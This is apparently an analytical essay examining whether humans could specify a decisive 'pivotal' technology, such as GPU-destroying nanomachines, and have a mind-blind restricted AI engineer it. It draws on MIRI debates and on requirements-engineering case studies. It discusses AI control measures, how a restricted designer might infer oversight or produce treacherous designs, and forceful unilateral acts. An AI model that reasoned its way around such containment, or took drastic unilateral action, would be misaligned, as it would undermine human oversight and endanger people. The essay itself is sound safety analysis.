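# Can people choose a decisive technology and leave only its engineering to a restricted AI?

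## The proposal to divide choice from engineering

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some people who study its risks expect that a sufficiently powerful AGI would destroy humanity or permanently take control from it if the AGI's aims differed from those its developers intended. A few of them have argued that one powerful new technology could end this danger, but that only AI could invent it in time, which means the remedy would require the same kind of system they worry about.

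One proposed way to limit the danger is for people to decide which hardware the world needs and how precisely it has to perform, and for an AI to work out how to build it. The AI would know engineering but have no model of people, rivals or politics. The idea owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, though he expects it to fail.

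### The acute risk period

The *acute risk period* is the time during which someone could build an AI that destroys or permanently disempowers humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI (2017) used the phrase in a fundraising appeal, where it reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that humanity would need a stable period without time pressure to work out what such a future looks like. The acute risk period would have to end first, which would take some "risk-mitigating technology". MIRI thought the most likely way to get this technology soon enough was an AGI that automates a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks and has no more capability than those tasks demand.

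Yudkowsky explained the urgency in an essay on MIRI's website. The ability to build AGI spreads because computer chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He guessed that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to. A leader gains nothing by building only a weak, harmless AI, because somebody less careful will catch up. If all the powerful developers hold back together, they only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress halts worldwide. He concluded that somebody has to use the lead while it lasts.

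In a September 2021 conversation that MIRI published as a transcript, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed a window of three months to two years in which only a few developers have AGI. Yudkowsky said that if a decisive feat did not require superintelligence, people could do it now, and that he knew of no such feat.

The inference depends on what people could do now if they agreed to. Yudkowsky's own essay makes an exception for an enforced worldwide halt, and MIRI has since moved towards that option. In a strategy update, MIRI (2024) quoted its then leader Nate Soares, who wrote in December 2020 that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In November 2025, MIRI's governance team published a draft of an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence, and MIRI (2026) pointed to widespread calls for such an agreement. The case for inventing a way out with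 AI is probably best read now as a case for a fallback if governments do not agree to a halt or cannot enforce one.

### Pivotal acts and decisive technologies

A *pivotal act* is a single large action that ends the acute risk period, or nearly ends it. The original definition, in the *Pivotal act* entry on Arbital, covers actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Arbital is a reference site about AI alignment, and Yudkowsky wrote much of its material. According to the post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the entry dates from 2015 and the term caught on after MIRI released its 2021 conversations.

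The entry sets a strict standard for what counts as pivotal, because people who want their work to matter can nearly always find some chain of events that connects it to the fate of the world. It compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, and red ones are good while black ones are bad. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal, whereas one that raised it from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. Arbital lists a cure for cancer and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis among the achievements that do not qualify.

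The candidates that qualify as pivotal acts include raising human intelligence well beyond its present limits, copying human researchers into software and running them at high speed, and preventing hostile superintelligences from arising. Nanotechnology, meaning machines built at the scale of molecules, also qualifies if it gives its operators a direct route to one of the others. More generally, a *decisive technology* is hardware whose deployment would be a pivotal act or make one possible.

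Yudkowsky's usual example is to "burn all GPUs" (graphics processing units), the chips on which developers train and run large AI models. In the version he gave Ngo, self-replicating nanomachines spread through the open air and melt every GPU. He does not advocate this. In the essay he calls it a "mild overestimate" of how much power a pivotal act would take, and says it would be needlessly hard to align because the machines would have to find chips in a very complicated environment. He also says that every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people in politics will seriously discuss. He therefore picked an example he could disown when somebody took offence. He told Ngo that he had a different act in mind that would be easier to align, but he has chosen not to name it.

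The placeholder works well enough as a measure of power. It is a less useful test of whether people can hand the engineering to a restricted AI, because searching the whole planet for chips involves bystanders, owners and concealment, and some other technology might involve much less of all three. Nobody but Yudkowsky can check whether his unnamed act involves less of them.

### An engineer that does not think about people

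Two other Arbital entries contain most of the parts of the proposal. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AGI that carries out a series of orders from people, each of which can be completed with a bounded amount of effort. It can stop to ask its users what they meant. It does not forecast the distant future; in the discussion under the entry, a defender of the idea writes that this part is "up to the humans". The AI pursues the short-term goals that people set, and the outcome is good if people have correctly predicted where those goals lead.

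Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* adds a limit on what the AI thinks about. The AI would understand materials and technology extremely well but model minds only in ways its developers had approved. Detailed models of human or artificial minds could let an AI manipulate its programmers or improve itself, among other dangers. An AI without such models might still invent a decisive technology, but its developers would have to solve most of the other problems of controlling a powerful AI that takes orders.

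A commenter under the entry doubted that the restriction helps much. The commenter argued that if developers can more or less control an AI until it starts thinking about people, and then cannot, something is deeply wrong with their control and will probably cause trouble in another way. The commenter also thought it would be shocking if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety. The first objection is a good one against using the restriction as a substitute for alignment, but MIRI's plan did not do that. In a clarification added to the 2017 appeal, MIRI asked for minimal capability in addition to the hardest possible work on alignment.

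Yudkowsky later gave the strongest statement of the proposal in a reply to Eric Drexler, the engineer who analysed molecular machines in his book *Nanosystems*. Developers would build one AGI and try to make it corrigible, meaning it accepts correction and lets people shut it down. It would think about nanotechnology and a single application of it. It would not think about AI design, its programmers or any other mind, and an alarm would go off if it did.

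Yudkowsky was comparing the nanotechnology-only design with schemes in which several AIs watch one another for deception, which requires them to think about deception and about each other. He guessed that the nanotechnology-only design would be much safer, but he still expected it to end in disaster. Because he was ranking bad options, anyone who cites him in favour of dividing choice from engineering should cite both the ranking and the forecast. Drexler would rather divide design, planning and adversarial testing among systems with bounded tasks.

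Yudkowsky explained the ranking in his conversation with Ngo. He argued that a topic is dangerous when solving its problems puts harmful strategies within easy reach of a powerful mind. Ngo had suggested using AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky replied that this would probably require the AI to write AI code and to model human psychology in great detail. He considered both more dangerous than engineering nanosystems, which he also considered lethally dangerous. He expected the first workable solution to be "98%" not thinking about dangerous topics and 2% thinking about one such topic without coming up with a strategy that kills everyone. The percentages are figurative, but the 2% matters because an AI that never thinks about people can still design a molecular machine that kills them, either by mistake or because its aims are wrong in some way unrelated to politics.

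### Ignorance, abstention and confinement

The proposal calls for a *restricted designer*, an AI that solves an engineering problem without knowing about people, rivals and politics or reasoning about them. It works without a *strategic model*, a representation of agents, their aims and how they would respond to an action. Three ways of making an AI safer are easy to confuse here, and they fail for different reasons.

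An ignorant AI is one whose developers have kept people, institutions and conflict out of its training. It has no knowledge of these subjects to recall, but it might still work some of it out. Yudkowsky told Ngo that nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but lacks the basic ability to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. It is harder to say how much designing a molecular machine has in common with outwitting a person. Ngo thought that an AI could come to understand mathematics, and perhaps some other sciences, better than people do without acquiring goals about the world. Yudkowsky replied that people who do not know what such abilities share will overestimate how far apart they are. Neither had experimental evidence for his view. In practice, developers rarely try to keep an AI ignorant in this way, since they train their systems on enormous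 amounts of Internet text, much of which is about people.

An abstaining AI has the knowledge, or could quickly get it, but does not use it. In the car comparison, this is a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to, and Yudkowsky allows that developers might at least ask for such a system. The *Behaviorist genie* entry sketches one design that is close to ignorance and one that abstains. In the first, developers build an AI that does not improve itself and whose algorithms they know, and they give it little capacity for modelling people. In the second, the AI detects when a problem threatens to become one about minds and diverts it to a small class of permitted models. This second design needs a reliable way to tell every time the AI is modelling a human. Arbital includes cases where the AI models something that humans have partly affected, which covers most places where anyone would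 install hardware.

A confined AI may reason about anything, including strategy, but people restrict what it can do with the results. Arbital gives an extreme example, an AI that outputs only proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. A program checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. According to the entry, there is no obvious way to save the world with such a device. An AI that designs hardware could not work under those conditions, because people have to receive the design and build from it, which makes the design a very powerful output. Yudkowsky told Ngo that every output of an AI affects the world, even if its developers describe the task as purely intellectual.

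So confinement can do little for this proposal beyond closing off channels other than the design itself. Yudkowsky's version relies instead on an AI that starts out ignorant of minds and an alarm in case it begins to reason about them anyway.

### Four premises

For the division to work, four things have to be true. The table gives each one with the sections that test it.

| Premise | What has to be true | Sections that test it |
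|---|---|---|
| People can pick the technology | They can tell which hardware would be decisive before anybody has a design for it | Choosing the technology before knowing what can be built |
| People can write a sufficient specification | Any design that meets their description of the hardware's behaviour, within the stated tolerances, will do in the world what they want it to do | What a specification must contain for the division to work; Deployment conditions; Adversaries who respond; Side effects |
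| A restricted designer can meet the specification without a strategic model | The engineering problem, once people have stated it, contains no hidden questions about people | Whether the designer can do without a strategic model |
| People can check the result and deploy it | They can tell a good design from a faulty or treacherous one, then build and install the hardware | Checking a design that people could not have produced |

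People might need an AI's help to choose or specify the technology. A second AI could then do the strategic thinking while the one that designs the technology stays restricted. The section on keeping the strategic model in a separate system covers this arrangement.

The premises do not specify who should do any of this. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity should make a large change of course, but objects to getting the whole change from one act by one person, institution or AI. An institution willing to carry out such an act has bad effects on the world before it does anything, and these could outweigh the benefit or prevent the act. The entry on task-directed AGI raises a related worry, that an AI which follows orders is a temptation to its users for as long as they have it. Dividing choice from engineering does not help with either problem, because it leaves people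 to decide how to use a tool that has no views on whether they are using it well.

The premises also have to be judged together, because a failure in one tends to lead to a failure in another. Suppose the people who specify a GPU-melting machine ask for a certain success rate against the chips now in use, without considering that the owners might hide their chips or redesign them so that the machine no longer recognises them. If the designer follows the specification exactly, the machine meets it but the acute risk period continues. If the designer tries to anticipate the owners, it needs a strategic model. People could avoid this dilemma by choosing a technology that works where few owners or rivals can interfere with it, but that leaves fewer options, and perhaps none that is decisive.

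## What a specification must contain for the division to work

If a GPU-melting machine met its specification but the acute risk period continued, that would be an extreme case of a familiar engineering failure. In *The meaning of requirements* (1997), the British software engineer Michael Jackson describes systems that produce disastrous results even though the hardware works and the software satisfies its specification. He traces such failures to mistakes about the world in which the system runs. With Pamela Zave of AT&T Bell Laboratories, he worked out what a specification must contain for someone to build from it without knowing the world it is meant for. Their framework reached its mature form in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997).

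### World, requirement and specification

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) separates the *machine* to be built from its *environment*, the part of the world that the machine is meant to change. In one of Jackson's examples, a lift, the machine is the controlling computer, and the environment includes the shaft, the motor, the buttons and the passengers. The machine and the environment share only certain events and states. The computer can switch the motor on and off, and it receives a signal from a sensor at each floor. It cannot directly observe or control the position of the car, or a passenger who gives up waiting and leaves.

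The *requirement*, R, is what people want to be true in the world once the machine is in use. In the lift, R is that the car stops level with the floor where somebody pressed a button, give or take half an inch. R concerns only the environment, which Zave calls "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

The *domain assumptions*, W, are statements about the world that people assume are true whatever the machine does. For the lift, two of these are that a floor's sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and that the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. The *specification*, S, describes the machine's behaviour where it meets the environment. In this case, the machine switches the motor off when the sensor comes on. The car then stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which is close enough.

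In general, a correct specification satisfies

W, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows from W and S by logic, with no other facts about the world. (Jackson's own letter for the assumptions is E, for environment.) The last condition prevents a kind of cheating. People could defend almost any specification by saying that hardware of this sort will, as things stand, have the effect they want. Jackson points out that "if W and S, then R" would itself be a further claim about the environment. If the argument needs such a claim, people have to write it into W, where somebody can ask whether it is true.

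An engineer must also be able to build directly from a specification. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a list of definitions from "Four Dark Corners", includes this requirement in its definition of a specification. Jackson and Zave give three rules for meeting it. A specification may mention only events and states that the machine shares with the environment. It may constrain only those that the machine controls. Whether the machine should act must depend only on what has already happened.

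They illustrate the rules with a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The owner wants no more people to enter than have paid. The turnstile's computer receives a signal when a visitor inserts a coin or pushes the barrier, but not when the visitor gets through, so the specification cannot mention entering. It cannot demand coins either, because visitors control those. The computer does control the lock. W includes the facts that every entry follows a separate push and that nobody can push a locked barrier. The specification therefore only has to require that the barrier stay locked whenever the number of pushes so far equals the number of coins. Pushes then cannot exceed coins, and since entries cannot exceed pushes, the owner's requirement is met.

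### Who holds which part

Under the proposal, the requirement R is that the acute risk period ends. People know R and the relevant facts about the world, W, which cover where the world's chips are, who owns them, what the owners will do, and a great deal of physics. The restricted designer receives only the specification, S.

This is close to what Jackson recommends for ordinary software, where he wants programmers to be able to judge a program without mentioning the customer's requirement or the properties of the environment. The proposal also requires a more modest specification than some other work on AI risk. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg address how to define and communicate the goals of a superintelligence. Here people have to describe only a piece of hardware, although a complete description does nothing to ensure that the AI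 wants to build it faithfully.

Jackson's programmers had two advantages that a restricted designer would lack. They wrote for general-purpose computers, whose behavior the manufacturers had already documented. A designer of molecular machines has to account for heat, dust and moisture, so people must move the relevant physical assumptions out of W and into S. Human programmers also know far more about the world than any specification contains, so they can object to an absurd one. A restricted designer is deliberately unable to do this, at least where the absurdity concerns people, so mistakes of that kind go straight into the design.

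The three rules exclude some natural ways of describing a pivotal act. Suppose people want a machine to melt a chip only if its owner would otherwise use it to train a dangerous AI. The owner's intentions are not an event that the machine shares, and the condition refers to the future. People would have to substitute something the machine can detect, such as the arrangement of circuits on the chip, and then use W to show that the substitute serves the same purpose.

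Each substitute needs what Jackson calls a designation, an informal rule for recognising the thing a term refers to. He requires the rule to be good enough for the conditions the system will meet throughout its working life. A missing designation contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator showed that a valve was shut when it was open, because it responded to the current in the electromagnet that operated the valve, not the valve's actual position. Recognition errors also limit what the rest of the system can achieve. If a rule for recognising GPUs misses three in every hundred, the machine will leave those three intact however well its other parts work.

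### The test and the ways to fail it

The division between choice and engineering holds when people can write an S in terms the designer can use, W and S together imply R, and W stays true after deployment. This can fail in four ways.

| Failure | In a lift | In a machine that melts GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| W is false | The car rises 10 inches after the motor stops, and people assumed 8 | People assume that outside air reaches every data centre, but some are sealed |
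| Deployment makes W false | Tenants start to use the new lift for freight, and the heavier car stops in a different place | Owners move their chips underground after the first ones melt |
| S is too weak | People specify when to start the motor and forget to specify when to stop it | People ask for 90% of the world's GPUs, and the other 10% are enough to train a dangerous AI |
| Nothing can satisfy S | People demand a faster response than any computer can give | People demand a range of sensors that will not fit in a machine of the permitted size |

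People would discover these failures at different stages. If nothing can satisfy S, an honest designer will come back without a design. Anyone who can describe a world in which W and S are true but R is false can show on paper that S is too weak. People have to observe the world to find a false assumption in W. Observation before deployment doesn't help with an assumption that deployment will falsify, because W has to describe the environment with the machine already running. Jackson says traffic patterns and human habits are notoriously hard to predict in this respect.

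An impossible specification can also make a proof that W and S imply R meaningless. If S conflicts with the physics in W, the two imply any R, because anything follows from a contradiction. A careful version of the test therefore requires all the statements to be consistent with one another. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* calls this version a satisfaction argument.

Sometimes every specification that a machine could satisfy is too weak to achieve what the customer wants. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. An ordinary lift cannot detect which passenger pressed which button, so no program can do this unless somebody changes the environment first. If ending the acute risk period depends on what AI developers intend, and no device can detect their intentions, the people behind the proposal have the same problem.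 They would need to change the world by other means, such as getting governments to register every large computer, before they had an engineering problem to hand over.

### The runway at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed in heavy rain at Warsaw. Its braking equipment worked as specified, but the plane ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died, out of 70 people on board.

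An airliner slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, with reverse thrust from the engines and with ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift and put weight on the wheels. Spoilers and reverse thrust could bring the aircraft down if they came on in flight, so the A320's control logic allowed them only when there were signs that it was on the ground:

- The spoilers needed either compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides.
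- Reverse thrust needed compressed shock absorbers on both sides.
- The wheel brakes, in their normal mode, needed a wheel speed on both sides above 80% of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated.

The crew had no means of overriding the lock on the spoilers and reverse thrust.

In the test's terms, R requires spoilers and reverse thrust to work on the runway and stay off in the air. S is the set of thresholds. W must include the assumption that an aircraft travelling along a runway soon has its weight on both main gears or its wheels turning fast. At Warsaw that assumption was false for nine seconds. The crew had heard a warning of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and came in fast, banking the aircraft against a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the runway and the left gear at 1,525 metres.

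Leyman (1996) reconstructed the forces in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*. When the nosewheel came down at 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes and the wheels only 9.3 tonnes. Compressing both shock absorbers takes 12.6 tonnes even when the load is evenly divided, so the aircraft would have braked about four seconds late with its wings level too. The runway was also under about 3 mm of water, and the tyres slid over it instead of spinning up. When the left gear settled and the spoilers and reverse thrust unlocked, 1,275 metres of runway remained. The wheel brakes took effect about four seconds later, and the aircraft left the runway at 72 knots.

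Van Lamsweerde uses the Warsaw crash to show how a wrong assumption can cause a fatal error in an otherwise correct derivation. He states the assumption as "the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway". This simplifies the real logic, which also used the load on the gear, and it obscures the fact that only one direction of the "if and only if" failed. The aircraft was on the ground, but the logic did not detect the signs of it. The opposite error, which would have released the spoilers in the air, did not occur. Stricter thresholds make that error less likely, but they also make the system more likely to miss a real landing. Whoever sets the thresholds has to know how pilots land in bad weather.

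The pilots' instructions were part of the problem. By Leyman's calculation, the logic worked up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual let crews add up to 20 knots when they expected windshear, which left a margin of 3 knots. Airbus's own manual allowed 15, which left 8. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway about 29 knots too fast. The thresholds' safety margin depended on a number in a manual that the airline controlled.

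The specification alone did not cause the accident. Polish investigators attributed it to the crew's decisions and treated the braking design as something that limited what the crew could then do. Leyman estimated the effect of changing one factor at a time. If contact by one main gear and the nosewheel had been enough to start the braking, as on the Airbus A330 and A340, the aircraft would have needed 2,745 metres of the 2,830 available. If the aircraft had come in only 20 knots too fast, it would have needed 2,700 metres. Either change would have prevented the overrun, and he saw no point in singling out one cause.

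Leyman had heard informally that Lufthansa then advised crews to use less flap in extreme weather, which repairs W, and that Airbus changed the logic to shed some lift at touchdown, which repairs S. Both repairs were possible because thousands of other landings were still to come. Whoever deploys a decisive technology may get only one attempt, and would have to find problems like the wet runway and the cautious pilot beforehand.

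### Contracts between components

The lift and the turnstile are single machines in a fixed setting. A decisive technology would have many parts, and other organisations would make, transport and operate them. Engineers can divide such systems formally with an *assume-guarantee contract*, a pair (A, G) where A is what a component needs from its surroundings and G is what it delivers if A holds. *Early Design Exploration of Aerospace Systems Using Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2024) likens contracts to datasheets, in which a manufacturer promises performance only under stated operating conditions.

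*Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) defines a component as the set of behaviours it can show. A component implements a contract with assumptions A and guarantees G if, in any surroundings that satisfy A, every resulting behaviour satisfies G. One contract refines another if it allows at least the same surroundings and guarantees at least as much, so a supplier can deliver to a stricter contract without anyone rechecking the rest of the system. If the contracts for the parts combine into a refinement of the contract for the whole, separate teams can design the parts independently and know in advance that the result will work.

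The specification S given to a restricted designer should probably be a contract. Its assumptions, A, would describe in physical terms the temperatures, materials and power supplies that the hardware will meet. People would not tell the designer why they expect those conditions.

Contracts also help people write S. Suppose they have a contract (A₁, G₁) for the whole system and a contract (A₂, G₂) for everything in it except one missing component. An operation called the *quotient* gives the least demanding contract for the missing component that still makes the whole system work. The component's designer may assume A₁ and G₂, meaning that the system is in its intended setting and the other parts do their jobs. The component must then secure G₁ and A₂, meaning that the system does its job and the conditions the other parts depend on are preserved.

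People who write specifications by hand tend to leave out A₂. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose cameras and laser scanner report the positions of nearby workers accurately only while the robot turns slowly. A steering program that turns the robot fast can satisfy everything in a description of its own task and still cause a collision. Tests that replace the other components with ideal stand-ins can never expose the fault, because an ideal stand-in works however fast the robot turns. Damera and colleagues are concerned with language models that write such programs. A language model designs exactly to the text it receives, without the knowledge of neighbouring parts' needs that human engineers pick up in design reviews. That is a fair description of a restricted designer too. The paper recommends computing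 the language model's specification from a model of the whole system.

The calculation requires a written contract for every neighbour. A factory or a shipping company could supply one, but a rival government will not, so people would have to guess at its contract.

If A fails, the designer has promised nothing, which is a serious gap when the hardware is dangerous. A machine that copies itself could satisfy its contract and still do anything at all as soon as the temperature leaves the stated range. Incer and colleagues describe a remedy: join several contracts so that each guarantee applies whenever its own assumptions hold. One contract might require the machine to melt chips between 0 and 40 °C, and a second, which people would still have to think of, might require it to stop copying itself after 30 days under any conditions.

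### How people derive a tolerance

A *tolerance* is the permitted range of a specified quantity. To derive tolerances, people work out the total error the requirement allows, then divide it among the sources of error.

The warehouse robot has to stay at least 0.40 metres from a worker. Its scanner reports the distance with some error *e*, and by the time the robot acts, the report is *t* seconds old. The robot and the worker may have been moving towards each other all that time. A simplified version of the bound that Damera and colleagues use is

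true distance ≥ reported distance − *e* − (robot's speed + worker's speed) × *t*

In an example with invented figures, the steering program keeps the reported distance above 0.70 metres, which leaves a margin of 0.30 metres for scanner error and movement. If the scanner's error is up to 0.05 metres, 0.25 metres remain for movement. The robot travels at up to 1.0 metre per second and the worker walks at up to 1.5, so they approach each other at up to 2.5 metres per second. The report must therefore be no more than 0.10 seconds old.

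The engineer who designs the scanner's electronics needs only that last figure. The specification no longer mentions the worker, who appears only in W, as a walking speed. The proposal is meant to achieve the same separation on a much larger scale. But if the worker runs at 4 metres per second, the true distance can fall to 0.15 metres while every component stays within tolerance. People could have allowed for a running worker by requiring reports no more than 0.05 seconds old, but the scanner's designer could not have known that this was necessary.

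This calculation adds up the worst cases. When errors are random and independent, engineers often take the square root of the sum of their squares instead, because the errors will seldom all be large at once. Three errors of 0.10 metres then combine to about 0.17 metres instead of 0.30, which permits looser tolerances and cheaper parts. W must then include the assumption that the errors are independent. This may be reasonable for vibration and electrical noise, but a person who wants the hardware to fail will try to make the errors coincide.

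Requirements for a decisive technology would often also be statistical, such as a minimum share of chips destroyed. Van Lamsweerde warns that satisfaction arguments become much more complicated for such requirements and that engineers have little support for handling them.

### Requirements that people discover while designing

Many engineers would object that nobody can write S in this orderly way. *Requirements Iceberg* (Berry, 1997) quotes a talk in which Jackson himself said two things are known about requirements, that they will change and that they will be misunderstood. The objection applies even to the turnstile, whose owner also wants everybody who has paid to be able to enter. No machine can literally ensure that, since other visitors or a police cordon may be in the way. Jackson and Zave record the wish informally and make it precise only when they work out how the turnstile's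 mechanism can serve it. According to van Lamsweerde, engineers on larger projects seldom know at the start where the boundary between the machine and the world will be.

If this is right, people cannot write S once and get a finished design back from the AI, and the designer will learn more than the first specification contains. For example, if people reject one design because it glows visibly and the next because it hums, the designer can infer that somebody might be watching.

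The test still works, because it applies to the final S, however many drafts came before it. People can change their requirement when they learn what is feasible, as described in the next section, and then check again that W and S imply R. Jackson and Zave were missing a fact about a mechanism, and once they had it, they could do the reasoning about visitors themselves.

The division would be very hard to sustain if most revisions required one person to understand both the engineering and the human side. In an example from Van Lamsweerde, a car's automatic handbrake releases when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator and wants to leave. On a hot day the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, and the brake releases with nobody ready to drive. He finds the fault by obstacle analysis, in which engineers negate each assumption and look for conditions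 that would make the negation true.

A restricted designer could do part of that search by listing everything that speeds up an engine. People could then check which items occur when the driver is not ready. This works for a handbrake because the list is short and people understand every item on it. For a molecular machine, the list might have millions of entries, most of them meaningless to anyone who had not designed the machine.

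## Choosing the technology before knowing what can be built

People have to choose the hardware before they can write a specification, so the proposal first assumes that they can tell which hardware would be decisive before anyone has designed it. Yudkowsky's best-known argument about pivotal acts seems to count against this, because he holds that any sufficient act must draw on knowledge that people lack. If that includes knowing which technology to choose, a designer that knows only engineering cannot supply it.

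### The argument against weak pivotal acts

A weak pivotal act would be one that an AI could perform while too limited to be dangerous. In an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues in five steps that none exists.

1. Nobody can end the acute risk period today, because the developers who would have to stop do not want to, and they are about as capable as anyone who might try to stop them.
2. If people knew of a sufficient act and could carry it out, they would not need to wait for AI.
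3. An act that has to wait for AI therefore depends on the AI working out something that people have not. At the least, the AI knows that some sequence of actions leads to the world they want.
4. An AI that can work this out is better than people at that kind of problem, so they cannot foresee everything its plan will do.
5. Such an AI is not "passively safe", which is his term for a system that is harmless because it is weak.

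He adds that developers can let an AI fail millions of times at a task that is easy to repeat, but not at building nanotechnology. They cannot make a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs either, because people would notice. The AI therefore has to learn on safe tasks that are easy to repeat, then apply its skill in an unfamiliar and dangerous setting.

The second step is weaker than it looks, because people may lack something other than knowledge. They may lack agreement, as with the worldwide halt that MIRI now favours, or they may lack labour. An AI that supplied only labour could carry out a plan that people fully understood, although a rival with similar AI could presumably use it to resist. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes the passage behind steps 1 to 3 but expresses doubt about what follows, where Yudkowsky has an AI carry out the forceful act.

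### Knowing the goal without the means

The third step matters most for the division between choice and engineering. The fact known only to the AI has two parts. The first is that a certain sequence of actions produces hardware that behaves in a certain way, which is a matter of physics and chemistry. The second is that hardware that behaves this way produces the world people want. In the previous section's terms, this second part is the claim that W and S imply R.

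Yudkowsky's argument shows that people lack at least one half of the knowledge they need, but not that they lack the second half. If their ignorance were purely technical, they could choose the technology and leave its engineering to a restricted designer. The designer might still be dangerous for the reasons in steps 4 and 5, but the danger would not come from asking it for strategy.

People have sometimes known a goal long before they knew how to reach it. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gives two examples. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for the motion of rockets and calculated that liquid hydrogen and oxygen could drive one into space, but gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke proposed, about 19 years early, that three satellites in fixed positions above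 the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals to nearly the whole world.

Clarke could be confident that his satellites would do the job because nobody was trying to defeat them. Yudkowsky's argument begins with the claim that people are stuck because they have opponents. For a decisive technology, then, the second half of the missing fact includes how those opponents will respond to it. People know a good deal about governments and companies, but they would have to predict reactions to a machine that nobody has seen.

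### The candidates

Researchers have analyzed the physics of molecular machines at length, but the machines have no definite task. In a later conversation in the series MIRI published, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what inventing them would take. Yudkowsky expected the result to resemble a corrected version of Drexler's *Nanosystems*, and to rest on equations or other abstract concepts that nobody has yet. He said that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, can neither invent nor use such concepts. He compared this to steam engines, which by his account did not work until engineers had the mathematics of heat.

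The history of steam fits the first premise better than he suggests. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712, about fifty years before Joseph Black measured latent heat. A mine owner needed no theory to ask for a machine that kept the pit dry without burning too much coal. People could likewise say what molecular machines must do before they have the concepts to design them, but nobody has done so for the GPU-melting machines. Factories would replace the melted chips, so the machines would have to stop new ones too, and somebody would have to decide for how long. Ordinary processors can also train AI models, though less efficiently, so somebody would have to decide which chips to target. Until people settle these questions, they cannot tell whether the machines would be decisive.

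Supporters of whole-brain emulation, the copying of people into software, have a fairly clear use for it. They would run thousands of fast copies of very good thinkers to watch AI projects around the world and step in before any became dangerous. A thousand copies at a hundred times human speed would do 100,000 person-years of thinking in a year. Epoch AI mentions brain emulation among the subjects for which people have already worked out engineering pathways. But the most important tolerance is how faithful the copy has to be, and nobody knows which small errors would change a person's judgement or loyalties. That is partly a question about minds, which a restricted AI is not supposed to consider.

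Enhancement of human intelligence is the vaguest of the four. Its advocates would have to say how many people need enhancing, by how much and how soon. A method that works only on embryos would take decades, far too long for the window that Ngo and Yudkowsky had in mind. The argument that enhancement would be enough assumes that small differences in intelligence have enormous effects. Yudkowsky told Ngo he would have no right to be surprised if a civilisation with IQs 30 points lower never reached AGI. Ngo thought it would be a strange coincidence for humanity to be so close to the threshold. Even if Yudkowsky is right about intelligence below the present human level, small increases above it might not have such large effects.

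Enhancement and emulation are awkward examples of a chosen technology because neither does anything to stop a careless developer. Both produce more capable people, who then have to find something that does. Choosing either one postpones the strategic choice and leaves it to these better-qualified people, which may be sensible but is not what the first premise describes.

The fourth candidate is hardware to verify limits on AI chips, which would let governments check that nobody is using more computing power than a treaty allows. Its purpose is the easiest to state, and engineers have begun to write threat models for it, which the section on adversaries discusses. It would make a pivotal act possible only if governments also agreed on the limits and enforced them. Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented during the later conversation, found some encouragement in arms control, saying that the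 treaties on biological weapons had no provisions for verification and failed, whereas verification of nuclear and chemical weapons worked.

Ngo's use of the same history counts against choosing early. Before anyone knew how to make a nuclear bomb, he said, it would have been hard to describe how arms control could go well. Once people understood uranium enrichment, they could make much better plans. Similarly, limits on computing power looked less promising before modern machine learning made clear how important computing power is. Yudkowsky replied that a complicated technology does not always offer more ways to control it, though he found the argument that a narrow supply chain for AI chips would help somewhat persuasive.

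Any specification for such hardware would also need to account for how fast algorithms improve. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given result 44-fold in seven years. Suppose a dangerous training run takes 10,000 chips when engineers write the specification. At that rate, it would take about 230 chips seven years later, and a device that could only detect runs of 10,000 chips would miss it. Yudkowsky thought that the great powers might keep control for those seven years under favourable conditions, but that a new kind of algorithm could eventually force them to control individual GPUs.

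No one has published a full argument for any of the four that the hardware, given stated facts about the world, would end the acute risk period. Yudkowsky may have such an argument for the task he will not name.

### How a lighter warhead changed the missile

People have chosen world-changing hardware before they could build it. One example is the Atlas, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile. In January 1951 the US Air Force gave the aircraft manufacturer Convair a contract for a missile with a range of 5,000 miles and a permitted error of 1,500 feet, meaning that half the warheads should land within that distance of the target, according to the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile*. Warren Museum's *Atlas (SM-65)* adds that the warhead was to weigh 8,000 pounds and that Convair responded with a design 160 feet tall.

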